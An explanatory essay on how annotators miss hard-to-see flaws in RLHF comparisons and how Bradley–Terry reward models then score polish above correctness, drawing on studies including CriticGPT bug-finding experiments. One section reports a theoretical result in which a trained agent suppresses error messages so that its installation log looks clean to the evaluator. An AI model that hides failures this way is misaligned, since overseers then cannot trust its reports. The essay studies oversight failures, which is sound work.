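# Annotator errors on hard-to-evaluate comparisons in RLHF preference data

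## Preference labels, reward models and why annotators disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's choices between responses. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and this unit of data is called a comparison. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of comparisons to score responses. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. RLHF depends on annotators picking the better response, which is hard on some comparisons.

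A prompt might ask for a program that merges overlapping room bookings. One response is short and tidy, with clear names, a comment on each step and a confident explanation at the end. The other is long and clumsy. Both programs correctly merge the prompt's example, bookings from 9 to 11 and from 10 to 12, into a single block from 9 to 12. But when a short booking lies wholly inside a long one, the tidy program keeps the short one's end time. It merges bookings from 9 to 17 and from 10 to 11 into a block from 9 to 11, so the room appears free all afternoon. The clumsy program gets this case right. An annotator with ten minutes runs only the prompt's example, sees two correct outputs and picks the tidy program, though also testing a booking inside another would have changed her mind.

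### From comparisons to scores

Most later work follows the method behind InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine responses yield 36. Ranking produces comparisons efficiently, but one mistake can affect several of them. A contractor who overrates one buggy program in a ranking of nine can get up to eight comparisons wrong.

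Other projects show two responses and ask how strongly the annotator prefers one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary label before training, so weak and strong preferences count the same. The label is also only relative, and Lambert points out that the chosen response may be the less wrong of two wrong answers.

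When several people label the same comparison, developers usually take the majority label, sometimes after dropping the comparisons that divided annotators most. *Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization*, the method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), instead uses the labels to estimate how reliable each annotator is and which label is most likely right. AI judges now supply many labels too, but Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert also reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Outsiders therefore learn about annotator error largely from research datasets and dedicated experiments.

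The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. To train it, developers need a link between scores and choices, and the standard link is the Bradley–Terry model. Writing r(A) for the score of response A, it takes the probability that an annotator prefers A to B to be

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

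The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

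Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which training averages over the dataset and pushes down. If the reward model already puts the chosen response 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13. At equal scores it is 0.69, and with the chosen response 2 points behind it is 2.13. The calculation contains no term for whether the annotator was right. A label that favours the buggy booking program pulls that program's score up just as a correct label would pull up the other's.

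Developers can use the finished scores to pick the highest-scoring of many responses, or fine-tune the language model on responses picked this way. In the classic form of RLHF, they run reinforcement learning with the score as the reward and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write the objective as the average score minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's response probabilities have moved from the original ones. The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the score is only a proxy for quality, and strong optimisation may produce responses that score well without being good. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate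 reward model, but it relies on the same assumptions about annotators because its loss comes from the same Bradley–Terry formula.

### The annotator inside the formula

The formula can be read as a theory of human error, in which annotators pick the better response with probability σ(β × quality gap). The quality gap is how much better that response is when judged with full information and enough time, and β measures how closely annotators' choices track quality. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β approaches infinity their error rate approaches zero. For values in between, they err more often when the quality gap is smaller. Annotators who choose this way are called Boltzmann-rational, and economists and psychologists call the same idea the Luce–Shepard choice rule. Standard reward modelling uses the same β for every annotator and comparison.

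The assumption is convenient, but it also has two theoretical justifications. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that if we know only the average reward a chooser's choices achieve, the Boltzmann distribution describes her without any further assumption. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) takes another justification from earlier work on bounded agents. The chooser begins indifferent and can use a limited amount of energy to find out which option is better, and β represents that amount. Under this interpretation, a fixed β is suspect for the booking programs, because ten minutes gets an annotator much further in comparing two birthday greetings than in comparing two programs.

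Researchers have loosened the assumption in several ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early variant in which annotators follow the Boltzmann rule 90% of the time and pick at random otherwise, whatever the question. Other variants give each annotator a separate β. Liu and colleagues consider even that restrictive, because the same person may be much more reliable on some types of prompt than on others. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) lower β for individual comparisons that a language model flags as possibly driven by a cognitive bias. They object that a fixed β treats every departure from the better response as uniform random noise, when many departures are systematic.

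### Taste, small gaps and missed flaws

Suppose four annotators label a comparison and split three to one. The split alone does not reveal why.

Annotators may disagree because they want different things. One may prefer a brief answer and another a thorough one, or they may hold different views on a contested moral question. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research that treats such disagreement as ambiguity, interpretation or plural values, and cites a study of 1,500 participants from 75 countries in which preferences about model behaviour varied with person and context. These disagreements are not mistakes, so more careful checking would not resolve them. The Bradley–Terry model still fits them poorly because it assumes all annotators share one scale of quality.

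Annotators may also disagree because the responses are about equally good. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, reports considerable disagreement even between labelers who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent, and notes that pairs of similar outputs in particular lacked a clear right answer. The Boltzmann assumption describes this situation well. Because the responses are close in quality, annotators waver between them, and a wrong pick does little harm.

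In the booking example, all four annotators wanted a working program, but three missed the large quality gap between the programs. How much a flaw matters is separate from how hard it is to find. A spelling mistake in the first line is trivial and obvious, while one wrong end time can be serious and take half an hour to discover. Difficulty-dependent error is annotator error that becomes more frequent as checking takes more effort or knowledge, whatever the quality gap, and the Boltzmann formula does not account for it.

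The formula can greatly underestimate how often annotators pick the worse response. Suppose the quality gap between the two booking programs is 3 and β = 1. The formula then predicts that about 5% of annotators will pick the buggy program, or 9% with the extra allowance for random choice one time in ten. Now suppose that the detection probability, the chance that an annotator notices the deciding flaw, is 30% within ten minutes, and that everyone who misses the bug picks the tidier program, which is the buggy one. Then 70% pick the buggy program. No positive β can reproduce that result, because the formula predicts that more than half of annotators will pick the better response, however small β is.

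A majority vote doesn't help either, because voting reduces error only when each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. If three annotators each have an independent 70% chance of picking the buggy program, the majority picks it 78% of the time, so voting makes the error more common.

The weak point of the Boltzmann-rational model is its assumption that people know the reward and that randomness enters only when they choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that its own learners would have to estimate the reward perfectly to be perfectly Boltzmann-rational. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) similarly assumes that people recognise good behaviour when they see it, but concedes that this will be less true where they lack expertise. Simulations support this concern. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning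 Rewards* (2022), fitting β to simulated people with systematic biases gave better results overall than using a default value, but a tuned β could not always capture the biased behaviour.

Another possible cause is that some annotators have no preference and answer only because the task requires it, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They are mostly concerned with value-laden questions such as harm ratings, and accept that clear differences in quality probably do elicit real preferences. This applies to the booking programs only if the annotator can see the difference. Real comparisons also mix the causes, as when one annotator misses a bug and another sees it but cares more about readability. How much of the disagreement in a dataset comes from taste and how much from error is an empirical question, and the remedy depends on the answer.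 An annotator who missed the bug needs more time or better tools, while differences in taste require some way of representing several views.

### Agreement, kappa and gold labels

The most commonly reported figure for datasets is inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second, unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time. These rates don't show which group was right more often.

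Raw agreement also needs a correction for luck, because two people who toss coins over a pair of responses will agree half the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two annotators label 100 comparisons. Both pick the left response on 40 and the right response on 35, and they disagree on the remaining 25, so observed agreement is 0.75. If the first annotator picked left 50 times and the second 55 times, chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.50, and κ is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. κ can be low even when observed agreement is high. If both annotators had picked left 90 times out of 100, chance agreement would be 0.82, and matching labels on 84% of comparisons would give a κ of only 0.11.

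Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes. Suppose four annotators each label twenty comparisons like the one between the booking programs, with the tidy, buggy program on the left in ten and on the right in ten. All four run the example from the prompt, miss the bug and pick the tidy program every time. Each pair of annotators agrees on all twenty, chance agreement is 50%, and κ is 1, even though every label is wrong. If one of the four is replaced by somebody who finds every bug, the share of correct labels rises from 0 to 25%, but average agreement between pairs falls to 50% and average κ to 0. A manager who screened annotators by agreement would dismiss the only accurate one, and a method that infers reliability from the labels alone can make the same mistake.

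Shared mistakes of this kind are not unusual. Horter and colleagues cite the best-known example from psychology, in which people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Annotators can also make the same mistakes when they share a time limit and a preference for surface features they can judge at a glance, such as length, formatting or a confident tone. Asking the same person twice does not reveal these mistakes either. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Her answers are perfectly consistent but measure something other than what the developers intended.

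Counting annotator errors requires a gold label, which is a verdict from a check more reliable than the annotator, such as a test suite, a reference solution or experts without a time limit. The error rate is the share of comparisons on which the annotator's label contradicts the gold label. Gold labels can also be wrong or incomplete. A test suite with no case of one booking inside another would pass both programs, and a verdict on correctness does not establish which of two correct programs a user would rather maintain. Gold labels are also easiest to obtain where RLHF needs annotators least, because developers who have a reliable automatic check for mathematics or code can, as Lambert describes, build the preference pair from it directly. Checking a long argument about history or law requires an expert and may take far longer than the annotator's ten minutes.

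## What a Bradley–Terry model infers when annotators miss flaws

If most annotators miss the bug in the tidy booking program, a reward model trained on their choices will score that program too highly. The size of the error depends on how often annotators notice the bug and what they base their choice on when they miss it. A simple model with invented numbers shows both effects.

### From missed flaws to reward gaps

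Imagine a comparison in which one response has a flaw serious enough to settle the choice. With detection probability d, the annotator notices the flaw and picks the better response. Otherwise she goes by surface features, and the better response wins with probability q. The probability of a correct label is therefore

P = d + (1 − d)q.

The value of q is 0.5 when the two responses look equally good at a glance, higher when the better response also looks better, and lower when the flawed one looks better. If 30% of annotators notice the booking bug and everyone else picks the tidy program, d is 0.3, q is 0 and P is 0.3.

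To find the reward gap that training produces, write g for the better response's score minus the worse one's. If many annotators label the comparison, the average loss is

−P log σ(g) − (1 − P) log σ(−g).

The slope of this loss is σ(g) − P, so the loss reaches its minimum where σ(g) = P. Solving for g gives the log-odds of a correct label:

g = log(P / (1 − P)).

When two responses look equally good, q = 0.5. If the flaw is a crash on the first run, d might be 0.9, which gives a P of 0.95 and a reward gap of 2.94. If the flaw is a wrong end time in an unusual case, d might be 0.2, which gives a P of 0.60 and a reward gap of 0.41. That is a near-tie, a comparison with a reward gap close to zero. The reward model penalises the second flaw about a seventh as much as the first, even though both might harm a user equally, because the gap reflects how often annotators noticed the flaw, not how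 much it matters.

The result is worse when the flawed response looks better. With d = 0.2 and q = 0.3, P is 0.44 and the gap is −0.24, so the worse response gets the higher score. This reversal happens whenever P is below one half. Rearranging d + (1 − d)q < 0.5 gives the condition

d < (0.5 − q)/(1 − q).

Suppose annotators who notice a flaw always pick the better response, and those who miss it pick the better response with probability q. If q = 0.3, a Bradley–Terry model gives the flawed response the higher reward when fewer than about 29% of annotators notice the flaw. This threshold rises to 50% if everyone who misses the flaw picks the flawed response, and falls to zero if they choose at random (q = 0.5). Hidden flaws alone can therefore shrink the reward gap but not reverse it. A reversal also requires surface features that favour the flawed response.

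### Correctness against polish

Reward models score features that appear in many responses, so errors on some comparisons affect the scores of responses in others. The simplest such model is a linear reward with one weight for correctness and another for surface polish. Suppose that every comparison pits a correct response against a flawed one. The correct response is more polished in half of the comparisons, where q = 0.7, and less polished in the other half, where q = 0.3.

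The reward gap is the correctness weight plus the surface weight in the first half of the data, and the correctness weight minus the surface weight in the second. Setting each gap equal to the log-odds of a correct label gives two equations for the two weights. At d = 0.9, annotators label 97% of the first half and 93% of the second correctly. The log-odds are 3.48 and 2.59, so the correctness weight is 3.03 and the surface weight is 0.44. At d = 0.2, they label 76% and 44% correctly. The log-odds are 1.15 and −0.24, so the correctness weight falls to 0.46 and the surface weight rises to 0.70.

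| Labels used for training | Wrong labels | Correctness weight | Surface weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws (d = 0.9) | 5% | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| Hidden flaws (d = 0.2) | 40% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Easy flaws, then 39% of labels flipped at random | 40% | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Half easy flaws, half hidden flaws | 22.5% | 1.32 | 0.54 |

Every annotator in this example puts correctness first whenever she can see it, but the reward model trained on hidden flaws gives more weight to polish. The random flips in the third row produce the same share of wrong labels, but they shrink both weights towards zero and leave correctness with far more weight than polish, because a random mistake is as likely to go against the polished response as in its favour. The overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the errors do.

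There is some evidence that real reward models have this problem. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, they often put more weight on length or agreement with the user and less on features such as factual correctness, and unreliable annotation is a major reason. This pattern fits the second row, but annotators who like long answers would also produce it.

In the last row, which covers hidden flaws in polished responses, 56% of annotators still pick the flawed response, but the reward model trained on the mixture scores the correct one 0.78 higher. It learned from the easy comparisons to reward correctness, and this generalises to the hard ones. That only happens if the reward model can recognise the hidden flaw and treats it as the same kind of error as the easy one. For example, training on many crashes doesn't help a reward model penalise a wrong end time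 that it can't detect.

The illustration leaves out several other things. Annotators sometimes suspect a flaw without being sure, and sometimes imagine one in a correct response, which lowers P even when d is high. Serious flaws often have visible symptoms, so d and the quality gap are not fully independent. The illustration also assumes that an annotator who sees the flaw always chooses correctly, but she may slip or care more about something else. Developers stop training before the fit is exact and often have only one label per comparison, so actual reward gaps won't match the log-odds precisely.

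### Random mistakes and close calls

The random flips in the table are an example of uniform error, which strikes every comparison at the same rate. If a share ε of labels flips at random, the probability of a correct label changes from P to P′, where

P′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε)(P − 0.5).

When 10% of labels flip (ε = 0.1), the gap of 2.94 shrinks to 1.82 and the gap of 0.41 shrinks to 0.32. As long as fewer than half the labels flip, the larger gap stays larger and no gap changes sign, so more data can make up for the noise.

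Uniform error was a reasonable assumption in early work on learning from comparisons. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained game-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of video clips. Each clip lasted about 1.7 seconds, and contractors judged only what they could see happen in it, so they were unlikely to miss a flaw. To keep the reward model from overfitting to mistakes, the researchers assumed that contractors answered at random 10% of the time and replaced the Bradley–Terry probability p with 0.9p + 0.05 for every pair of clips.

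Using the game score as a near-gold label, the researchers estimated that the contractors made mistakes at a rate of 5% to 10%. To test the effect of such mistakes, they replaced the contractors with a program that preferred the clip with more points, and made it mislabel clips at various rates. Rates of 5% to 10% had little effect in most of the nine games but did serious damage in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips give the reward model no information, and each wrong label on an informative pair probably does more harm.

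Random mistakes did not explain all the problems with the human labels. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the annotators penalised deaths, which the game score ignores, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. These annotators weren't missing anything, but their choices differed from the score in a consistent direction, which a 10% allowance for random answers cannot correct.

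The same allowance for random answers slightly increases the error when most annotators pick the worse response. If 44% pick the better response and the developer assumes that one answer in ten is random, the fitted gap moves from −0.24 to −0.27. The correction strengthens whatever preference the majority shows, because it is based on the assumption that noise has hidden part of a real preference.

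Even so, the uniform assumption has persisted. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Feedback* criticizes existing methods for cleaning preference data because they often assume homogeneous noise. *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, instead treats the chance of a flipped label as dependent on the particular comparison. That fits the problem of hidden flaws better, but the chance could depend on many things.

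Annotators' error rate may depend on the quality gap between the options. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) formally assumes that the probability of a correct label increases with the true difference in reward and never falls below one half. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this assumption. If so, annotators mostly err when the options are close in quality and a mistake does little harm. For example, contractors in the Atari study who watched short clips of *Q\*bert* failed to register whether the agent had covered one tile or two. The omission made little difference over longer stretches of play, and the learned reward still tracked the score well.

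Error rates can be high without any hidden flaws if annotators make more mistakes when the quality gap between responses is smaller. For two responses to the same prompt whose quality is normally distributed, Sun and colleagues calculate that about 67% of labels are correct when quality varies little, and about 84% when it varies roughly three times as much. An annotator who gets a third of her labels wrong may therefore fit the Bradley–Terry model if many of her comparisons are close.

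Sun and colleagues also state when annotators' choices would fit the Bradley–Terry formula. They assume that each annotator adds a personal bias to the true quality of each response and picks the one with the higher total. The formula holds exactly if the difference between her two biases is drawn independently for every comparison from a standard logistic distribution. That distribution is centred on zero, so the annotators' biases favour neither response on average. A hidden flaw breaks this condition. Everyone who misses the booking bug overrates the same program, so the biases no longer cancel out. Difficulty-dependent error can therefore be common on comparisons with a large quality gap, where gap-dependent error is rare.

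### More labels, and what choices cannot reveal

Collecting more labels reduces the uncertainty about P but doesn't change P, so it has the same problem as the majority vote on the booking programs. If P is 0.44, the better response has roughly a one in ten chance of winning a majority among 100 annotators and almost no chance among 10,000.

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model converges on the true reward, up to an additive constant, as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the true reward. When missed flaws also affect those choices, the same argument shows that the model converges on the log-odds of the choices instead.

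Using different annotators may not help. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that mistakes can be correlated across annotators, for example when instructions to select text that meets certain constraints lead them all to prefer evasive answers. It also argues that people can give poor feedback on hard-to-evaluate examples even with perfect information and extended time. If so, d stays below 1 for some flaws no matter how much a developer spends on each label.

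Missed flaws can't be detected from the labels alone. Suppose 60% of annotators choose response A. They may all have seen everything relevant and found A slightly better, with a quality gap of 0.41. But A could also be far better, with a decisive flaw in B that only 20% of annotators noticed while the rest chose at random. Or 43% could have noticed the flaw while the others tended to choose B because it looked more polished. In all three cases, the probability of choosing A is 0.60 and the Bradley–Terry reward gap is 0.41. This is an identifiability problem, because the explanations predict exactly the same data and no amount of it can distinguish them.

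Having many comparisons doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the linear example, annotators with d = 0.2 produced weights of 0.46 for correctness and 0.70 for polish. Annotators who saw every flaw but cared more about polish, in that proportion, would have produced the same choices and weights.

Agreement rates from real projects are ambiguous for the same reason. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the most difficult comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The most difficult comparisons were between two summaries from the same model, and the easiest were between a model's summary and a human-written reference. Two summaries from one model are likely to be close in quality and also hard to tell apart, so either could explain the lower agreement.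 The researchers also agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the difficult comparisons, but about 95% of the time when they had discussed them. Discussion may have revealed details that some of them had missed, or some may have deferred to their colleagues.

Choices alone don't show whether two responses are close in quality or annotators are missing a flaw, so a developer needs other information. *ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, notes that response times and agreement between annotators can be rough signs of how strong a preference is, but are often noisy and confounded. A quick answer may mean that the better response was obvious, or that the annotator looked only at the formatting. Gold labels are more informative, and so is an experiment that changes the detection probability d. If annotators get more time and d rises from 0.2 to 0.6 on responses that look equally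 good when the flaw is missed, the probability P of choosing the better response rises from 0.60 to 0.80. If the responses are close and annotators have already seen everything that matters, extra time should change little.

### Formal results on annotators who see only part of the picture

The detection model is simplified, but researchers have proved related results in more general settings. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator who sees only part of what an AI system did. She forms a belief about the rest, works out how good the behaviour is on average under that belief, and then chooses by the Boltzmann rule.

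The booking programs fit this description if the annotator sees only the output on the prompt's example. Suppose she thinks the tidy program has a 90% chance of being correct and the clumsy one 80%, and that a correct program is worth 3 points more than a buggy one. The expected gap is then 0.3 points in favour of the tidy program, and she picks it 57% of the time. The true gap is 3 points in favour of the clumsy one. Her reasoning may be sensible, since tidy code is often more reliable. She errs because this program is an exception, and she couldn't have known that from what she saw.

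Lang and colleagues start from a theorem by Skalse and colleagues about evaluators who see everything. If such evaluators follow the Boltzmann rule, the full set of choice probabilities determines the total reward of every course of behaviour, up to an additive constant. This works because σ has an inverse, so each probability corresponds to exactly one gap in total reward. If evaluators see only part of what happened, but the same events always produce the same view, the same inversion means that standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns how good the behaviour looks to them rather than its actual reward.

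Their main theorem compares a system trained to maximise that apparent reward with one that is truly optimal, assuming that neither is optimal by the other's standard. Apparent performance minus true performance equals the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the behaviour, minus the average amount by which she underestimates it. The trained system has higher apparent performance and lower true performance than the truly optimal one, so this difference must be larger for the trained system. Compared with the optimal system, it must therefore increase overestimation, which the researchers call deceptive inflation, or reduce underestimation in a way that lowers true performance, which they call overjustification, or both. Neither requires the system to intend anything.

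They illustrate both outcomes with an agent that installs software while an evaluator reads the log. In one case, the agent can suppress error messages, and if the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a silent log, training favours suppression. In another, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the evaluator is too suspicious of silence, training favours verbose logs that she would rather not read.

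Lang and colleagues show that telling the learning system what the evaluator believes may not be enough to recover her true reward function, even with unlimited data and a perfectly accurate account of her beliefs. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Her choices therefore depend only on the average value she places on success with and without suppressed errors, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. A reward function that gives an enormous value to success with suppressed errors can fit those choices as well as the true one. This is a formal version of the identifiability problem. In some environments, the structure of the task leaves only one reward function that fits.

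The researchers tested the remedy on four simulated cases in which standard RLHF had failed. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs produced the best behaviour in three, but they attributed one of these successes to luck because their theory had predicted that ambiguity would remain. The environments were tiny, and the system knew the simulated evaluator's beliefs exactly. The theorems also concern information that the evaluator never receives. An annotator who has the whole program in front of her but doesn't trace it is in a similar position, but the theory does not predict which flaws she will miss.

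### Can a better model of the annotator repair the scores?

Nobody will know an annotator's beliefs exactly, so it matters how much a slightly wrong model of them distorts the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study this for demonstrations, in which a person performs a task and the system infers what she wants. They first show that, for any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the system assumes but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived because her behaviour differs from the assumed behaviour only at the actions in the data.

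Their second result is more hopeful. If the probabilities of a person's actions depend on the reward in a suitably smooth way, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the assumed behaviour. A more accurate model of the person's behaviour therefore lowers the upper bound on the error.

Even setting aside the difference between comparisons and demonstrations, hidden flaws fall outside this guarantee for two reasons. First, the guarantee requires behaviour to respond to the reward, but in the detection model P depends only on d and q, so making the flaw twice as serious changes nobody's choice. Second, the mismatch is large. If the quality gap is 3, the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 predicts 95% correct labels. When the actual share is 44%, the divergence is about 1.04, compared with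 less than 0.001 when the flaw is easy to see and annotators are right 95% of the time.

Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that a wrong assumption about a human limitation can harm inference more than the limitation itself. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rational behaviour made inference worse by far more than the difference between one kind of irrationality and another. One simulated person was short-sighted and walked towards a nearby reward because she could not see a larger one further away. A system that assumed she had seen both inferred that the nearby reward was worth at least about as much. A reward model makes the same kind of inference about the annotator who picks the tidy program.

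*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model according to how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match her true preferences. A simple adjustment of this kind would use a lower β for harder comparisons. A 60% majority implies a quality gap of 0.41 when β = 1 and about 2.9 when β = 0.14, so lowering β can restore a gap that missed flaws have shrunk. But if missed flaws have reversed the gap, lowering β cannot restore it, because a 44% share for the better response implies a negative gap at any positive β.

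Correcting a reversal requires knowledge of which way annotators lean when they miss the flaw. If a developer knew d and q for a comparison, she could subtract the choices of those who missed the flaw and work out what those who saw it preferred:

share preferring the better response after seeing the flaw = (P − (1 − d)q)/d.

With P = 0.44, d = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the formula gives the correct answer, 100%. But dividing by a small d magnifies errors in the inputs. If the developer overestimates q by 0.05, the answer drops to 80%. Lang and colleagues prove a comparable result for evaluators' beliefs. When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward, but the size of the effect depends on how much the evaluator's view reveals. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops the idea of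 interpreting feedback through a model of the evaluator's beliefs, and its published version proposes a relaxation that relies less on that model being exact. Any such correction still needs evidence about which flaws annotators miss and how often.

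## Contractors looking for bugs in code written by ChatGPT

OpenAI has tested how well the people who label ChatGPT's training data can find bugs in code that ChatGPT wrote. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes criticism of code, and collected human reviews for comparison. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, so the bugs they missed are some evidence of how reliable a real product's training labels are.

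Each contractor read a programming question with ChatGPT's answer and wrote a critique, a list of comments attached to quoted pieces of code. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes per review. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks. They declined only 4%, usually because the text was not in English or the task was broken. The programs were typically short. These conditions were much better than those of the annotator of the booking programs, who was allowed ten minutes.

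### Inserted bugs and detected bugs

Researchers can only count missed bugs if they already know where the bugs are, so for one set of programs, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. In one illustration, a function should create several separate lists, but the edited version returns several references to a single list, so changing one changes them all. The output looks right when printed, much as the booking program's output looks right on the prompt's example. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed their bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not enforce this strictly.

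The other set contained mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. An earlier rater had given each of these answers a low score and pointed out a clear problem. The bugs are more natural, but selecting them this way leaves out the bugs that raters miss.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose ChatGPT's code contains 50 easy bugs, which a rater has a 90% chance of catching, and 50 hard ones, which a rater has a 20% chance of catching. The first rater catches 45 easy bugs and 10 hard ones. A second, equally good rater who sees only those 55 bugs would catch about 77% of them, compared with 55% of all 100 bugs and about 28% of the 45 that the first rater missed.

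As expected, unaided contractors wrote thorough critiques more often for the detected bugs than for the inserted ones. The inserted bugs were more severe on average, so the contractors did worse on the set with the more serious mistakes. This is partly because the people inserting bugs were trying to hide them, but it shows that a serious bug can be hard to find. Neither set shows what share of ChatGPT's natural bugs annotators miss, because the detected bugs are too easy to find and the inserted ones are deliberately hard.

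### Why the contractors missed bugs

Another contractor, who didn't know who or what had written the critique, read a description of the bug and rated on a seven-point scale whether the critique mentioned it. By this measure, CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT model with a suitable prompt each caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. Contractors also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on detected bugs.

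McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why people did worse. They give three reasons, in order of importance: contractors working alone made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge the task required (of a particular Python library, for example), and some of the inserted bugs were hard to spot.

This ranking is the researchers' judgement, not an experimental result, but it affects how to interpret the misses. A contractor who stops after two comments may have been able to find the bug, or may have seen it and left it out. The researchers found that critiques with more claims are more likely to include a given bug, and that models which invent more bugs also catch more real ones. The catch rate therefore depends partly on how much a reviewer writes. Misses caused by missing knowledge or hard bugs are closer to difficulty-dependent error, because the contractor's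 chance of success depends on what checking the code requires.

An annotator comparing two programs may notice fewer flaws than someone reviewing one, because she has twice as much to read and can pick a winner without finding any bug. But she can miss a flaw and still choose correctly, by luck or because the other program is obviously worse.

### Choosing between a passing and a failing program

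An experiment in the study's appendix is much closer to preference labelling. It used competitive programming problems, whose solutions can be checked with a test suite. McAleese and colleagues sampled many solutions from ChatGPT and paired ones that passed the tests with ones that failed. Contractors from the same pool had twenty minutes to decide which solution was correct, and they could not run the code. In one condition they saw only the programs, and in another they also saw an AI critique of each.

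Contractors' accuracy fell substantially as problems became harder. With enough sampling, the researchers could assemble sets of pairs of programs on which contractors struggled to tell the working one from the broken one.

This is better evidence about labels than the catch rates because it compares the contractors' choices with a gold label. It also leaves little room for taste, since the contractors had to say which program was correct rather than which they preferred. Liking short code or long explanations would not justify choosing the broken program.

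The experiment also helps to separate the effect of hard checking from that of small quality gaps. Every pair, easy or hard, contains one program that passes and one that fails. If only correctness counts, the quality gap is the same for every pair, and the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β predicts the same accuracy at every difficulty. Accuracy falls as the problems get harder, which contradicts that prediction and is what difficulty-dependent error would produce. Programming contests normally count a solution as wrong if it fails on one hidden case, though in everyday software one could reasonably consider a solution less bad if it fails on fewer inputs, as broken solutions to hard problems may.

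A Bradley–Terry model trained on such labels would turn the hardest pairs into near-ties, although a test suite separates them perfectly.

There is less reason to think that these labels would result in higher rewards for broken programs. McAleese and colleagues report that people struggled to tell the programs apart, but not that they usually picked the broken one. Two solutions that one model writes to the same problem may look much alike, and if they do, a contractor who misses the flaw is close to guessing. The booking programs are more dangerous because the buggy one is also tidier, and this experiment did not vary tidiness.

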